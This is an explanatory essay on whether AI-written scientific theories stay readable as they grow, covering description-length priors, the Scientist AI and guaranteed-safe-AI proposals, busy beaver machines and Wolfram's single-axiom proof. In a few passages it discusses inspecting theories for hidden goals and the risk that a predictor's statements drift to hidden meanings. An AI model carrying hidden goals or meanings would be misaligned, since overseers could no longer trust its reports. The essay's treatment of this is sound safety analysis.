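# Whether machine-generated scientific theories stay comprehensible as they grow in complexity

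## What it means to comprehend a theory written by a machine

A theory is a set of statements, equations or lines of program code from which predictions or conclusions follow. Newton's laws are a theory of how bodies move, and the rules of a board game, written as code, are a theory of which positions can follow which. For most of history people wrote every theory, so each had at least one reader who could say what it meant. AI systems now write some theories, and they also prove and disprove mathematical statements. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

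As machines write theories of larger subjects, the theories may become too long for people to comprehend. Whether they do depends largely on what "comprehend" means, because a person can fully comprehend a theory in one sense and not in another.

### Written theories and trained networks

A machine can write a theory in several forms. The simplest is an equation fitted to measurements. Another is a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models wrote Python code for "world models", which describe how an environment changes when somebody acts in it. A theory can also be a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a rule for how each effect's causes produce it. In mathematics, the machine may write a formal proof in a language so strict that software can check every step. That software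 is called a proof assistant (Lean is the best known), and the small trusted program inside it that does the checking is its kernel.

All of these are explicit theories, written in language, mathematics or code. A neural network holds its knowledge in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. It can predict that a dropped glass will hit the floor without containing an explicit law of gravity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses Go to show how much the two can differ. The game's nine rules fit on one page of code, which is a complete theory of which moves are possible. No computer can play perfectly, and strong play takes a large network such as AlphaGo, whose skill lies in its weights.

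Bengio and colleagues allow that a machine-written theory could, as a last resort, include every parameter of a specialised predictor. Such a theory would be fully explicit, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

### Reading, checking and understanding

Reading a theory means going through all of it. Checking it means establishing that it is correct, or that it predicts well, which doesn't require knowing why. Understanding it means grasping why it holds, well enough to use it in new cases and to say where it would fail. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of, but an example from school arithmetic can show that understanding differs from reading and checking.

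The puzzle comes from *The Power of 37*, a classroom lesson by Math for Love. Adding three copies of 3 together and multiplying the sum by 37 gives 333, and doing the same with 9 gives 999. The question is whether every digit from 1 to 9 produces itself three times in a row. Nine multiplications on a calculator show that it does, and the list of results is a complete proof. Anyone can read the list in half a minute and know that the trick works, but still have no idea why.

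The reason is that 3 × 37 = 111, so multiplying a digit by 3 and then by 37 gives the digit times 111. Somebody who has seen this can say at once that starting with 12 gives 12 × 111, or 1332, which is no longer a single digit repeated. They can also invent a new trick: since 11 × 101 = 1111, multiplying a digit by 11 and then by 101 gives that digit four times in a row. Knowing only the nine multiplications, though all of them are correct, doesn't help with either task.

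Now suppose the list had a billion lines. A computer could still check it, but nobody could read it. People might still understand the result if somebody found a fact like 3 × 37 = 111 that explained all the lines, but there may be no such fact.

Philosophers of mathematics call a proof or theory surveyable if it is short and clear enough for one person to go through and take in as a whole, which the billion-line list is not. The nine-line list is surveyable but explains nothing, so surveyability cannot be the same as understanding, though it makes understanding easier to look for.

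Checking a theory about the world also establishes less than checking a proof. Once the kernel of a proof assistant has accepted every step, the conclusion follows from the axioms. A theory about the world can only be tested against data, and passing the test supports it only under the conditions in which the data were collected. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data supported this rating because those patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have received less care, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, but someone who knew why the asthmatic patients had survived would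 have foreseen it.

Theories written as programs present the same difficulty. Software can confirm that a machine-written world model is well formed, that its probabilities add up to one, and that its states are reachable. It is harder to tell whether the program is right about the world. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* points out that in realistic applications there is no true world model to compare it with.

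### Holding a whole model in mind

Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote his paper because his field often used the word "interpretable" but seldom defined it. In the strictest sense he considers, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate the entire model at once, which he calls simulatability. In practice, this means that a person given the input data and the model's parameters should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton thinks human cognition is so limited that plausible answers differ by only several orders of magnitude.

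If comprehending a model means being able to contemplate all of it at once, models made of rules are not always easier to comprehend than neural networks, contrary to what many researchers assumed. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules, or a deep decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. So it is not enough for an AI to write its theories in plain language, because no one can contemplate ten thousand pages at once.

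Lipton also notes that the size of a model and the work behind one prediction can grow at very different rates. A decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, yet any single prediction takes only twenty answers. A person could follow every prediction they asked about and still see only a small fraction of the tree.

A weaker standard, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires only that each part of a model have an intuitive meaning. One node of a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A very large theory could meet this standard one part at a time. But the parts can mislead, because what one appears to mean may depend on the others. Lipton gives the example of a simple statistical model of flu, in which vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model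 also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

### Short and readable, or vast

The usual measure of a theory's size is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. Length matters because, in several designs for theory-writing machines, the machine gives short theories a higher probability than long ones before it sees any data. It then raises or lowers each probability according to how well the theory fits the data. The updated probabilities, taken together, are called the posterior.

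Selection among machine-generated theories may favor short ones. Those that survive would then resemble the theories of human science, as compact statements of cause and effect in mathematics or ordinary language, and a trained person could read them. Bengio and colleagues expect this and point to the laws of physics, which take very few bits to state. Their expectation has had little testing at scale. By their own account, the methods they would use to generate theories have so far produced only theories about narrow domains, short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to write.

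The other possibility is that the world, or large parts of it, has no short description that predicts well. A machine that follows the data would then write enormously long theories, and people would have to decide what to do with a theory that passes every check but that nobody can grasp as a whole. Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, fears that science could end up with models that predict experiments very well but that no human can understand. He thinks scientists would lose more than intellectual satisfaction, because they use readable theories to spot errors, find new hypotheses by analogy and connect disciplines.

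Jeannot compares this future to chess, where grandmasters cannot always explain why the best engines rank one move above another. The comparison is imperfect because he is worried about written theories becoming inaccessible, and a chess engine's judgement of a position is not a theory that anyone has written down. The rules of chess are written down, but they fit on a page. Jeannot's essay gives no example of a written theory that has become inaccessible, and how long such theories will be is an empirical question.

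### Two safety designs that depend on written theories

Comprehensible theories matter to AI safety researchers for reasons beyond science. When an AI's knowledge is stored only in its weights, people can test its behaviour but have great difficulty inspecting the beliefs behind it. If the AI wrote its knowledge down, they could check it for false assumptions or signs of a hidden goal before acting on its advice. Two prominent proposals build on this possibility.

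The Scientist AI is a design for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In the version that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues set out in 2025, a world model writes theories to explain observations, in the form of causal statements, and gives each theory a probability. A neural network called the inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories, weighted by probability. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that a certain action is dangerous, the inference machine should report a substantial probability of harm, and a safeguard could block the action. Along with an answer, the user would get a summary of the reasons and could ask for more detail on any of them. People are supposed to be able to read the theories, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the inference machine's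 quick answers would generally remain uninterpretable, much as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water cannot put into words a snap judgement about where the water will go.

Later versions write out less of the theory in advance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replace the two parts with a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true, and an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question. The Predictor can answer directly or by way of those statements, which then also serve as a readable trace of the reasoning. LawZero, the organisation that Bengio founded to build the system, describes the Predictor in *The Case for Scientist AI* as a "queryable" network of theories. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that questions and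 proposals draw out fragments of a causal model that until then was only implicit in the network. Under this plan, a human reader sees one piece of the theory at a time, and the rest stays in the weights. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could also hold beliefs that no statement expresses. LawZero is still building and testing the components.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it fails. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians and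 the weather, and the specification would be a rulebook for driving.

People don't need to understand all three equally well. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees and give the top rank only to proofs concise enough for humans to read and understand. They add in a footnote that a formal proof doesn't have to meet this condition, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it and people need to understand only that code.

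People cannot leave the world model to a proof checker, because the proof holds only relative to the model and the checker cannot tell whether the model matches the world. Small errors also add up. If the model has one chance in a thousand of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 500 steps guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of only about 61 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank causal models that human experts have fully audited well above black-box simulators, and experts can fully audit only a model they can work through. For human behaviour, they doubt that any model could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model list the ways people might behave, without predicting which they will choose, and that the verifier show that the AI is safe under every one.

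## How a preference for short theories works, and why it might keep them readable

Whether experts could read a machine-written world model depends first on its length. In the Scientist AI design, a preference for short theories determines how long a theory can be.

### The rule

In the 2025 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues give every theory a weight, which is the product of two numbers. One is the theory's simplicity prior, a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of description length. The other is its likelihood, the probability that the theory assigned to the data people actually observed. For a theory T with a length of L(T) bits, and data D:

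posterior of T given D ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D given T)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer. The longer theory is then 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable. To be equally probable, it would have to make the observed data 1,024 times more probable than the shorter one does. Ten bits is only a little more than one typed character usually takes up.

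The penalty has to be about this steep because the number of possible descriptions doubles with every added bit. If their probabilities didn't shrink to match, the total would exceed one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, infer from this that at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so short descriptions are scarce.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The most probable theory is then the one that minimizes the number of bits needed to write the theory plus the number needed to record the data with the theory's help. The less probable the theory made an event, the more bits the event takes to record. Choosing the theory with the smallest total is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes Johannes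 Kepler as having compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. Somebody who has the laws needs to record only how far each sighting departed from the prediction.

Length also determines how much data a learner needs. In the simplest case, the data has no noise and the learner picks the shortest rule that agrees with every example. Under Yang and colleagues' bound, about 70,000 examples are enough to learn a 1,000-bit rule with an error rate below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and a rule twice as long needs about twice as many. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same relationship when they expect a machine that first learns how the world works to need much less real data than one that learns directly from questions and answers, because the theory is much shorter than the skill of answering questions with it.

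### The case for readable theories

A preference for short descriptions affects a theory's structure as well as its length. A theory of how 30 kinds of exposure lead to 20 symptoms needs 600 arrows if it links every exposure to every symptom. If it introduces a disease that the exposures cause and that causes the symptoms, it needs only 50. Giving each effect few causes also shortens the description. A full table of how three yes-or-no causes combine has eight rows, while a table for twenty causes has more than a million.

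Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the machine's theories to be sparse causal graphs, made of many mechanisms that each involve few variables, with abstract concepts in between. Human scientists have usually explained the world in this form, and a reader could understand such a theory one mechanism at a time.

They also expect a penalty on theories that require a lot of computation. To weigh a theory, the inference machine needs the probability that the theory assigns to the data, which it can only estimate when the theory is large. A detailed, computationally demanding theory typically gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and a rough calculation is likely to miss them. The machine then underestimates how well the theory fits, which lowers the theory's posterior probability.

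Bengio and colleagues use this to explain why science has chemistry as well as quantum physics. Simulations can apply the quantum equations to small systems, but large molecules require too much computation. Chemical theories are less general and less accurate, but they take little enough computation for people and machines to use. For still larger systems, biology replaces chemistry for the same reason.

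A penalty on computation should favour theories that people can use, since scientists, like the machine, can't solve the quantum equations for a whole cell. But it doesn't favour short theories. The equations of quantum physics take very few bits to write, while chemistry and biology fill many textbooks. The penalty also depends on the machine's limits. Bengio and colleagues expect the machine's estimates to approach the exact values as computing power grows, so a stronger machine would need chemistry less.

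Even if the theories were readable, the inference machine's quick answers would still be opaque. Bengio and colleagues say this is because people seldom ask for an effect when they already know all its causes. Working out how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining is easy, but working backwards from wet grass to rain means weighing snow, sleet, a sprinkler and everything else the question left out. The network does this by fast approximation.

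The comparison with human science is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bengio and colleagues note, theories written by humans are interpretable by construction. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann argue that social life pushes human understanding towards a few simple principles. People have to demonstrate their knowledge to others and teach it, so it must fit into a conversation or a lesson. A system trained only to predict accurately has neither need, and Queloz and Beckmann expect it to be highly predictive but too complex for people to follow. The Scientist AI's prior penalises length, which would push it somewhat towards short theories, but the formula weighs length only against fit to the data and has no term for what a reader can understand.

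### How theories grow with data

A theory's length is counted once, but a better prediction saves bits on every observation. Suppose a correction takes 200 bits to write and saves 0.01 bits per observation. That is a tiny improvement, about the same as the saving per toss from knowing that a coin lands heads 56 percent of the time rather than assuming it is fair.

After 10,000 observations the correction has saved 100 bits, half of the 200 it added to the theory's length, and the corrected theory is 2^100 times less probable than the original. After 20,000 observations the two theories are equally probable. On average, only 1,000 more observations put the corrected theory ahead by 1,024 to 1, and after 30,000 in total it is 2^100 (about 10^30) times more probable.

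Only the amount of data has changed, not the correction. With enough observations, including any real regularity will shorten the description of the data by more than it lengthens the theory, even if the regularity is slight and of little interest to a human scientist.

Fitted numbers are especially cheap to add. From n observations, a learner can usually estimate a parameter only to within an error proportional to 1/√n, so there is no point in writing it down more precisely. That leaves about √n distinguishable values, and picking out one of them takes about half of log2(n) bits. The cost therefore rises very slowly with the amount of data, and the saving that justifies a parameter falls fast:

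| Observations | Approximate cost of one parameter | Saving per observation that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 bits | 0.005 bit |
| 1 million | 10 bits | 0.00001 bit |
| 1 billion | 15 bits | 0.000000015 bit |

The same arithmetic can favour a theory that includes all the parameters of a specialised predictor, which Bengio and colleagues allow as a last resort but expect to be rare because it is not compact. Suppose the predictor has a million parameters and is fitted to a billion observations. At 15 bits each, the parameters take up 15 million bits, or roughly 600 pages of print. The predictor makes up for that length if it saves just 0.015 bit per observation compared with the best short theory. For neural networks the true length is often shorter, because many of their parameters are redundant.

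### What limits the growth

One limit on a theory's length is the length of the true theory, if the machine's language can express it. Yang and colleagues point out that, without noise, the shortest rule that fits the data is never longer than the true rule, because the true rule also fits. Noise changes little. Random errors have no pattern, so writing them into a theory usually lengthens it by at least as many bits as it saves in describing the data. Once a theory has captured every regularity, more data will not make it longer.

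The true rule may be very long, though. The laws of physics are short, but they don't contain the street plan of a city or the evolutionary history of a beetle, and a theory that predicts such things has to include many particulars. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require that at least one correct causal model exist, and they support this by allowing models of any length. This makes it plausible that the machine can express a correct model, but gives no reason to expect that model to be short.

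A short rule may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues show that a language model trained on worked solutions can learn to copy a number that happens to match the answer in its training data. Copying is a shorter rule than solving the problem, but it fails when the number and the answer differ.

The amount of data also limits how long a theory can usefully be. A theory cannot save more bits than it would take to record the data without it, so one longer than the data never yields a net saving. For a million yes-or-no observations, the limit is a million bits, or about 40 pages. For the trillions of words used to train a leading AI model, the limit is far beyond what a person could read.

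More data can also make theories shorter. If a single principle accounts for fifty separate corrections, the rule strongly favours the principle, but only if the machine has found it and can rank it against the others. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the machine all existing human theories as candidates. It might still miss a better theory, but it would not overlook a readable one that people had already written down.

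### Short explanations without a written theory

By July 2026, the design no longer tied the length of a theory to the length of what people read. Bengio and colleagues still define the right answer to a question by a posterior whose prior favours short causal models. But these models now cover every claim about the world that can be put into words, far too many for a list of equations, so they treat a causal model as a program that takes a claim and returns the rule that makes it true or false. The system never prints this program. Training only pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that the posterior would give. In an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Bengio described the target as the predictor that "fits the data and has a small description length".

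People read the few statements that the Explainer proposes for a question, and the system can average over several such sets to reach its answer. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might form a proof sketch. The sketch can stay short even if the causal model behind it would take many volumes to write out, so explanations need not get longer as the theory grows. But because the theory is unwritten, nobody can measure whether it has stayed short.

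For a preference for short theories to keep them readable, the system's statements must also mean what they appear to mean. Most of the training data takes the form "this person claimed X", and the Explainer must always consider "X is true" as part of the explanation. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of writers say about it, and stating that fact takes fewer bits than explaining each remark separately. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that the most probable causal models will be built around facts about the world, expressed in words used in their ordinary sense.

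In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of such statements would drift. In response, the 2026 paper argues that a hidden meaning would add to the description length, so it would have to improve predictions enough to offset the extra bits. This is a weak defence when there is enough data. If an altered meaning adds 200 bits but saves 0.01 bit on each record, it breaks even after 20,000 records, and the training data would contain vastly more than that. Drift could be prevented by data on which the altered meaning predicts worse than the ordinary one. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and direct measurements to provide such data.

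The 2026 paper proposes to test this by rewording or translating a statement and checking whether its probability stays the same, but it reports no results. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that experiments could begin with models of fewer than about ten billion weights, trained from scratch.

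## Why a short theory can still be incomprehensible

Even if the preference for short theories worked perfectly and a machine summed up a large subject in one line, readers might still not know what the line's symbols stood for or what followed from it. Mathematics and computing already have short theories of this kind.

### Length depends on the language

A theory has no length until somebody chooses a language to write it in. The strict version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The complexity of some data x in a programming language U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest U program that outputs x. In the 1960s Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

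|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof works by translating programs. An interpreter for V is a U program that can run V programs, so putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that outputs x. K_U(x) is therefore at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

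A learner that starts with an awkward language needs at most c more bits to state a theory than it would in a better language, where c depends on the two languages but not on the amount of data. The savings from a better theory keep growing as data accumulates, so the extra bits matter less and less for prediction. But a human reader has to work through them before understanding anything, and c can be arbitrarily large for a strange enough pair of languages.

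A machine might use 20,000 concepts of its own, each of which takes 1,000 bits to define in terms people know. Its theory of a disease might take up 2,000 bits, less than a tenth of a page, but the definitions would fill about 800 pages. The recipe in the proof would give the reader all of those definitions, followed by a few lines written in the machine's concepts.

Human scientific theories also rely on concepts that must be learned first. The laws of physics look short to people who have spent years learning what a field and a derivative are. The designers of a theory-writing machine could build human terms like these into its language, which would give theories that use them a higher starting probability. But given enough data, a useful alien concept would still save more length in describing the data than its definition adds.

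### Short rules with distant consequences

A reader may know every symbol in a rule and still be unable to work out what it implies, as with the rules of Go. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this gap, which he called logical depth. The depth of x, at significance level s, is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

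depth_s(x) = min { running time of p : p outputs x, and length of p ≤ K(x) + s }

The allowance of s bits keeps the measure from depending on a slow program that is just one bit shorter than a fast one. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, since the shortest program for them is essentially a copy of the list. A deep object has a short description, but every short description of it takes a long time to run. A complete table of perfect moves in Go is probably very deep.

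The simplicity prior depends only on a theory's length in bits, so it gives a deep theory the same starting probability as a shallow one of equal length. The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how much depth can fit into a few bits. It concerns Turing machines, simple computers that read and write one cell at a time on an endless tape of 0s and 1s. A machine has a few internal states, and for each state and symbol a rule fixes what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Radó asked how long a machine with n states can run on a tape that starts as all zeros and still eventually stop.

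Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

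Each of the ten entries has 21 possible values, so about 44 bits can specify the whole table, fewer than a computer uses to store a six-letter word. The machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. A person following it by hand at one step per second, without breaks, would need about a year and a half.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the maximum number of steps a five-state Turing machine can run before stopping, among those that do stop. The proof had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. General-purpose algorithms settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then repeats a loop forever. No computer could simulate that many steps one by one, so watching the machine run would not reveal the loop.

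Antihydra has six states, and its table takes about 56 bits. Researchers have worked out what it does, and bbchallenge, the online project that organised the five-state proof, explains it in one sentence. The machine starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Whether it ever stops is a question similar to the Collatz problem, which is notoriously hard and asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1.

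Antihydra almost certainly never stops. Its progress can be tracked with a score that starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd one. The machine stops if the score reaches −1. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 numbers, about 275 billion, which took the score above 137 billion. If each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance p of the score ever falling one point below its present value would satisfy p = 1/2 + p³/2, which gives p ≈ 0.618. The chance of losing 137 billion points would then be about 0.618^(137 billion), a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros after the point.

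But the rule fixes every number, so they are not coin tosses. Nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever, and it remains unsolved. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines were still undecided at the end of October 2026, not counting equivalent ones. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value. Allen Brady said the same in 1990 of the five-state value, which has since been proved.

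By most standards, people understand Antihydra very well. They know its rule, have replaced long stretches of its computation with one line of arithmetic, and can compute its next billion numbers. But they can't answer the one question they care about, which is whether it ever stops. Somebody auditing a short machine-written world model could similarly be unable to tell whether the model ever allows a certain accident. No general method can answer every such question, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

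It is less clear how often this would happen. Busy beaver researchers look for the worst cases, and the general algorithms failed on only 13 of the 181 million five-state machines. A useful scientific theory also lets people answer many questions with little effort, or they wouldn't use it. Still, nobody could have picked out the 13 machines by reading their tables.

### What compression takes away

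The shortest possible description of something contains no pattern, because any pattern would allow a shorter one. Readers depend on patterns, such as familiar names, points repeated in different words, and intermediate results they can check before going on. Repetition also helps readers notice mistakes. A misprint in prose usually stands out, but one in the five-state table is hard to spot because the altered table still describes a machine.

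Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, shows what a reader loses. Textbooks build it from several axioms, most of which state familiar facts. One is commutativity, which means that the order of two terms makes no difference. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a mathematical software company, found that a single axiom is enough:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

Wolfram's single axiom for Boolean algebra is ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c, where a·b means "a and b are not both true". A reader can confirm it in a few minutes by trying all eight combinations of true and false for a, b and c. It is much harder to see that the rest of Boolean algebra follows from it. Wolfram's software found a proof of 307 steps. Proving even that a·b equals b·a takes 104 steps. In January 2025, Wolfram wrote in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody, including himself, had made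 much headway in understanding the proof in a quarter of a century.

Each step combines two equations that the software already has. In an easy step, part of one equation already matches one side of the second, and the software replaces that part with the second equation's other side. In a hard step, the software must first substitute for variables in both equations to create a match, so a reader must keep track of two sets of changes at once. More than half of the intermediate results in the proof of commutativity come from hard steps, including the first result, which comes from applying the axiom to itself.

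Storing and reusing those intermediate results, or lemmas, as human mathematicians do, makes the proof much shorter. When Wolfram expanded the 104 steps to use only the original axiom, he got 83,314 steps. Around the middle of the expanded proof, the expression that began as a·b had grown to 63,245 symbols, before it shrank back to b·a. But apart from commutativity, the lemmas that the 104-step proof relies on most don't correspond to anything Wolfram could find in the mathematical literature.

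He tried several ways of making them readable. Naming the most common expressions didn't help. He had the software prove 1,341 other theorems from the axiom and found 49 lemmas that appeared in every proof. When he took those for granted, the proof of commutativity dropped to 51 lemmas but was no easier to understand. With two well-chosen lemmas added as axioms, another proof went from 56 steps to 9, but those 9 were still very hard to follow. The language models of the time wrote good general introductions to the proof, but when he asked for details, they mostly repeated what he had given them.

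A machine that minimised length would select Wolfram's axiom over the textbook ones because it is a line or two shorter. The reader would then need 104 steps to prove that the order of the operands doesn't matter.

Wolfram leaves open whether somebody will find a concept that makes the proof clear. Mathematicians have usually found such concepts eventually, sometimes after centuries, but he suspects that this record overstates their success, because the areas that keep their interest tend to be the ones where good concepts turned up.

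People have had more success understanding a similar proof. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. Mathematicians including Alfred Tarski failed to settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of searching. The proof was hard to read because its lines were full of deeply nested negations. Bernd Dahn published a reworked version in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later rewrote the proof in a notation of nested boxes, which makes repeated parts easier to see than in a row of brackets.

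The Robbins proof was easier to make understandable partly because people had supplied some of its structure. Steve Winker had already shown that a much weaker condition would be enough to prove the conjecture, so readers knew what EQP had to derive and why. Kauffman's boxes made the text longer without adding to the logic.

### Names and the things they name

Names can restore much of what compression removes, but only if they are accurate. A causal model might have one arrow from "fire" to "smoke" and another from "smoke" to "alarm". If the three variables are renamed X17, X203 and X9, the model becomes harder to read but makes exactly the same predictions, because its calculations never used the English words.

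Explicit models in logic or probability may not be easier to interpret than neural networks. When people build a model by hand, they choose variables for which they already have concepts. When a machine learns the model from data, the variables have names like X17 and X203, and someone has to find out what each one tracks in the world, just as researchers do with the internal parts of a neural network. The machine could label its variables in English, but someone would still have to check the labels, because a variable called "fire" might really track hot days or the presence of a fire engine.

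However, people do work with very large explicit models. The Unity game engine models how objects move and collide, Pixar's RenderMan models how light behaves, and GLEAMviz models how epidemics spread around the world. These models may be too complex for any one person to understand fully, but an engineer who wants to know how RenderMan handles glass can find, read and change the relevant code, which nobody can do with the weights of an image-generating network.

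However, people divided these programs into parts that colleagues could work on separately, and gave the parts names those colleagues would understand. The programs therefore show that a huge explicit model can be usable if its authors write it for readers. Language models have learned from a great deal of such code and choose variable names much as human programmers do, so a theory written by one may well look like RenderMan. But reading the code can't establish whether the names are accurate. One has to change something in the world, or in a simulation of it, and see whether the variable called "fire" responds to fires and to nothing else.

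A more pessimistic view is that any model rich enough for human-level intelligence may be too complicated to interpret, whether it consists of program code or weights. Explicit models would then be easier to read than networks only when both were too simple for that level of intelligence. Readable models can still be useful, as epidemic simulators are. But the pessimistic view is harder to dismiss for general intelligence, because nobody has yet written an explicit model with that range.

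### Which description should be short

Researchers who study what neural networks compute face the same difficulty. A network's weights already describe it completely, but the researchers want a shorter description that people can follow. They usually use shortness as a guide, but they disagree about what should be short.

One popular approach looks for short descriptions of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input, by listing the few active features from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for a short description of the weights instead. It splits the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, and trains the pieces so that only a few would matter for any one input.

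Bushnaq and colleagues explain why a short account of each of a network's answers isn't enough. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training input, chosen so that it alone gives the right output. Every answer would then have an explanation one piece long, but the collection would be a giant lookup table, which doesn't show how the network works and fails on new inputs. To rule this out, they require that the pieces an input supposedly doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Their own pieces meet this test only partly, since a long enough search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

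They ultimately want to shorten the description of the computation, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. They regard the length of the weights in use as a stand-in for the length of that description, and say the field has no principled general measure of how simple a computation is.

Even with such a measure, the shortest description might not suit a human reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides the length of an explanation into the bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect, and the bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. Rewriting a model more compactly improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of the first kind as it adds of the second. If a rewrite saves 300 bits but introduces five unfamiliar parts that each take 100 bits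 to explain, the whole explanation gets 200 bits longer.

A computer can measure the representation cost from the model alone, so most research has concentrated on reducing it. The interpretation cost depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues hope that the two costs will usually fall together, because people often already have concepts for the regularities that a capable model exploits. They call this a conjecture and say their formal results don't rely on it. In practice, compressing networks has often produced parts that people can interpret.

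Gauderis and colleagues' framework leaves out the time it takes to reason from a description to its consequences. Ordinary description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which they acknowledge is a poor model of a human. They point to a newer measure, epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

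## When the answer comes from thousands of small theories at once

People might be unable to follow the reasons for a machine's answers even if each of its theories fit on one page, used familiar words and had consequences that a reader could work out. In the Scientist AI design, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories, and there can be an enormous number of them.

### Averaging over theories

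For a question x, a possible answer y and data D, the average is

P(y given x, D) = Σ_T P(y given x, T) × P(T given D)

The sum runs over every theory T, and each term multiplies the answer's probability under T by the posterior probability of T. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive, and a prediction made this way is a mixture.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug will damage the liver. Under theories with a combined posterior probability of 96 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent. Under the remaining 4 percent, the drug blocks an enzyme that the liver needs, and the risk is 90 percent. Weighting each risk by its probability gives 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.9, or about 3.7 percent. Relying only on the most probable theory would give a risk about 37 times lower.

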